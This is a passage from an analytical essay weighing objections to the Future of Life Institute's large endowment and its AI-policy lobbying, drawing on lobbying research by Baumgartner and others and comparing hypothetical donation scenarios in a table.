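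Both studies count against the simple claim that the richer side wins, but they may understate what money can do in a new field like AI. Most issues in Washington concern existing programmes, which already reflect earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans, in which banks had secured a central role long before the study began. A bank that kept its position would seem to have bought nothing new with its money. There was little AI law in 2021, so whoever influences the first laws may gain an advantage that lasts for decades.

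### Does a richer opponent justify the size?

FLI's supporters can reply to the equality argument that if unequal influence is the problem and the AI industry has the most money, a fund that opposes the industry makes politics more equal. On this view, taking away FLI's reserve while leaving Meta's lobbying budget alone would make influence less equal. Baumgartner's results give this reply some support, because a side's chances depended on its resources relative to its opponents' and not just on how much it had.

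The reply works only where FLI is opposing the richer side. It fits the dispute over state AI laws, where most of the industry's money was against FLI, much better than it fits FLI's 2023 proposal to limit open models. That proposal suited companies that sell closed models, and its opponents included Meta and IBM but also academics and volunteers with far less money than FLI. Having a rich opponent also does not justify FLI having so much more money than other charities that work on AI.

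Even when two rich sides spend equally on lobbying, they can crowd out other groups. Suppose a committee has time for ten hearings on AI in a year. If the industry and FLI both press it to deal with superintelligence, they might take up seven hearings, with equal time in each. Groups that work on racial discrimination in hiring software or on workers' rights would then have to compete for the other three.

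Some research supports this worry. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares Baumgartner's findings with those of political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both results can be true, because rich groups may cancel each other out when they disagree and still, together, have far more influence than the public.

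Baumgartner and colleagues also found that sides with more resources tended to work on issues that drew more notice from government and the press, although the correlation was only 0.25 and could partly reflect rich groups joining fights that were already prominent. The groups whose lobbyists had named the issues were richer than the others involved. Few of the issues concerned poverty or workers' economic security, and even liberal campaign groups worked mainly on the environment and consumer protection. Labour unions lost to business on nine of the 11 issues where the two were opposed. Coalitions that included citizen groups did better, winning seven of 16.

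None of this research covers AI, so it makes crowding out plausible without showing that FLI has caused it. A rich group can also help a poorer one that wants the same thing. When telephone companies campaigned against a 3 per cent tax on phone calls, they paid the whole cost and recruited consumer groups and organisations that represented Mexican-Americans, who said they had unusually high long-distance bills. The smaller groups wanted to abolish the tax too, but the companies led the campaign and needed them to give it "a human face". A civil rights group that joined an FLI campaign could gain in the same way and still end up working on FLI's priorities.

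### What does independence protect?

Reich sees some value in a foundation's freedom from outside pressure. Davis (2019), reviewing *Just Giving*, describes him as persuading himself to see his opening charge differently. Reich ends up defending foundations that pay for slow or risky social experiments. Companies have little reason to fund these, and politicians may avoid them because the results would come after the next election. Voters and their representatives can later decide whether to adopt what works.

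FLI's early work in Brussels fits this defence quite well. It was thinking about general-purpose models before most politicians had heard of them, and lawmakers were free to accept or reject its proposals. A large advertising campaign for a ban on superintelligence fits much less well, because FLI is trying to secure the public decision it wants as well as supply ideas for it.

The reserve that frees FLI from donors also removes a check on its mistakes. If FLI's forecasts about superintelligence turned out to be badly wrong, it could carry on until Lightcone's money ran out, whereas a group funded by subscriptions would probably lose members. FLI could also carry on if its forecasts were right but everyone was tired of hearing them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening, because FLI would keep campaigning in both cases.

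FLI could become more accountable without giving a donor power over it. It could appoint more directors from outside the group, or publish dated forecasts that other people could score.

### Three comparisons

Changing one fact about the gift at a time shows which facts each objection depends on. In the last hypothetical case below, Buterin gives the same sum on the same terms to a charity that campaigns against AI regulation.

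| Objection | $665.8 million from a million people | $2 million from Buterin | $665.8 million from Buterin, against regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor may profit or take control | Mostly disappears | Survives, and control is easier | No stronger on control; profit depends on the policy |
| The money buys too much attention | Survives | Mostly disappears | Survives |
| The directors answer to nobody outside | Survives unless donors get a vote | Weaker, because the charity must keep raising money | Survives |
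| Licences and limits on open models favour large companies | Survives | Survives | Disappears |
| Talk of extinction crowds out present harms | Survives | Much weaker | Disappears, though the campaign may block rules on those harms |

If a million people had given $666 each, no donor would have had much power over FLI. The IRS would have counted all the gifts as public support, so FLI could have passed the public-support test without becoming a supporting organisation. Legislators could reasonably have treated so many donors as a sign that the public cared. But FLI could have bought the same advertising, and after a single round of donations its directors would have been just as free to ignore the donors. Reich finds problems with small gifts too, according to his publisher, Princeton University Press, but he told Carver in *State-Sponsored Empire Building* that big donations and large foundations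 are the "most problematic for a democracy".

A large number of donors counts in a charity's favour only if they meant to support it. The many people who bought FLI's SHIB were speculating on a memecoin, not supporting a campaign about AI, so their numbers give FLI no democratic authority.

A gift of $2 million would have been close to FLI's yearly income before 2020 and would have covered about 16 days of its spending in 2025. Yet under section 501(h), a charity that spends $2 million a year may use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying, which is more than Bordelon reported for FLI in 2023. FLI could have paid for that lobbying at its old size, though with much less left for other work. It could not have paid for its 2025 marketing or grants, so the objection to the fund's size applies better to them than to the lobbying. The smaller gift might also have given Buterin more control, if FLI had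 needed him to renew it each year.

Comparing FLI's fund with the fund against regulation shows whether people apply the size objection consistently. A critic who would accept that fund but not FLI's is objecting to FLI's policies, and someone who accepts FLI's fund but would be alarmed by the other is also judging the policies rather than the size. It is still fair to worry more about the fund against regulation, because it would add to the side that already has more money, and Baumgartner's lopsided cases suggest that money works better for blocking laws. Leading the Future is a real example that only partly fits, because some of its donors have large investments in AI, so people can object to the source of its money as well as the amount.

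### Can money make a claim false?

Neither the size nor the source of FLI's money shows that FLI is wrong about AI. If people could not control a superintelligent system, that would be true no matter who paid for the warning. Likewise, Melanie Mitchell's argument that licences favour large companies would be no weaker if a large company had paid her to make it. To reject either claim, a critic has to find a fault in its evidence or reasoning.

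Funding matters more when people have to take a claim on trust. If a charity would recommend licences whatever the evidence showed, a senator can't learn from its recommendation alone whether they are needed. The studies it cites may still be sound, but the senator should find out what evidence the charity left out. A donor's financial interest is one reason to suspect this kind of bias. Another is a group's commitment to its cause, which FLI had before it received Buterin's money.

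A large fund warrants further scrutiny because a rich group might commission ten studies and publicise only the three that support its position. A legislator should also give less weight to agreement among five of the group's grantees than to agreement among five organisations with separate funders. The risk is the same when a technology company pays for the studies.

Legislators have most reason to ask who funds a group when its claims are hard to check. A government laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to children, and if it gets the same result as FLI, it hardly matters who paid for the first test. A forecast that superintelligence would escape human control can't be tested this way, so legislators have to rely more on the judgement of the people who make it.
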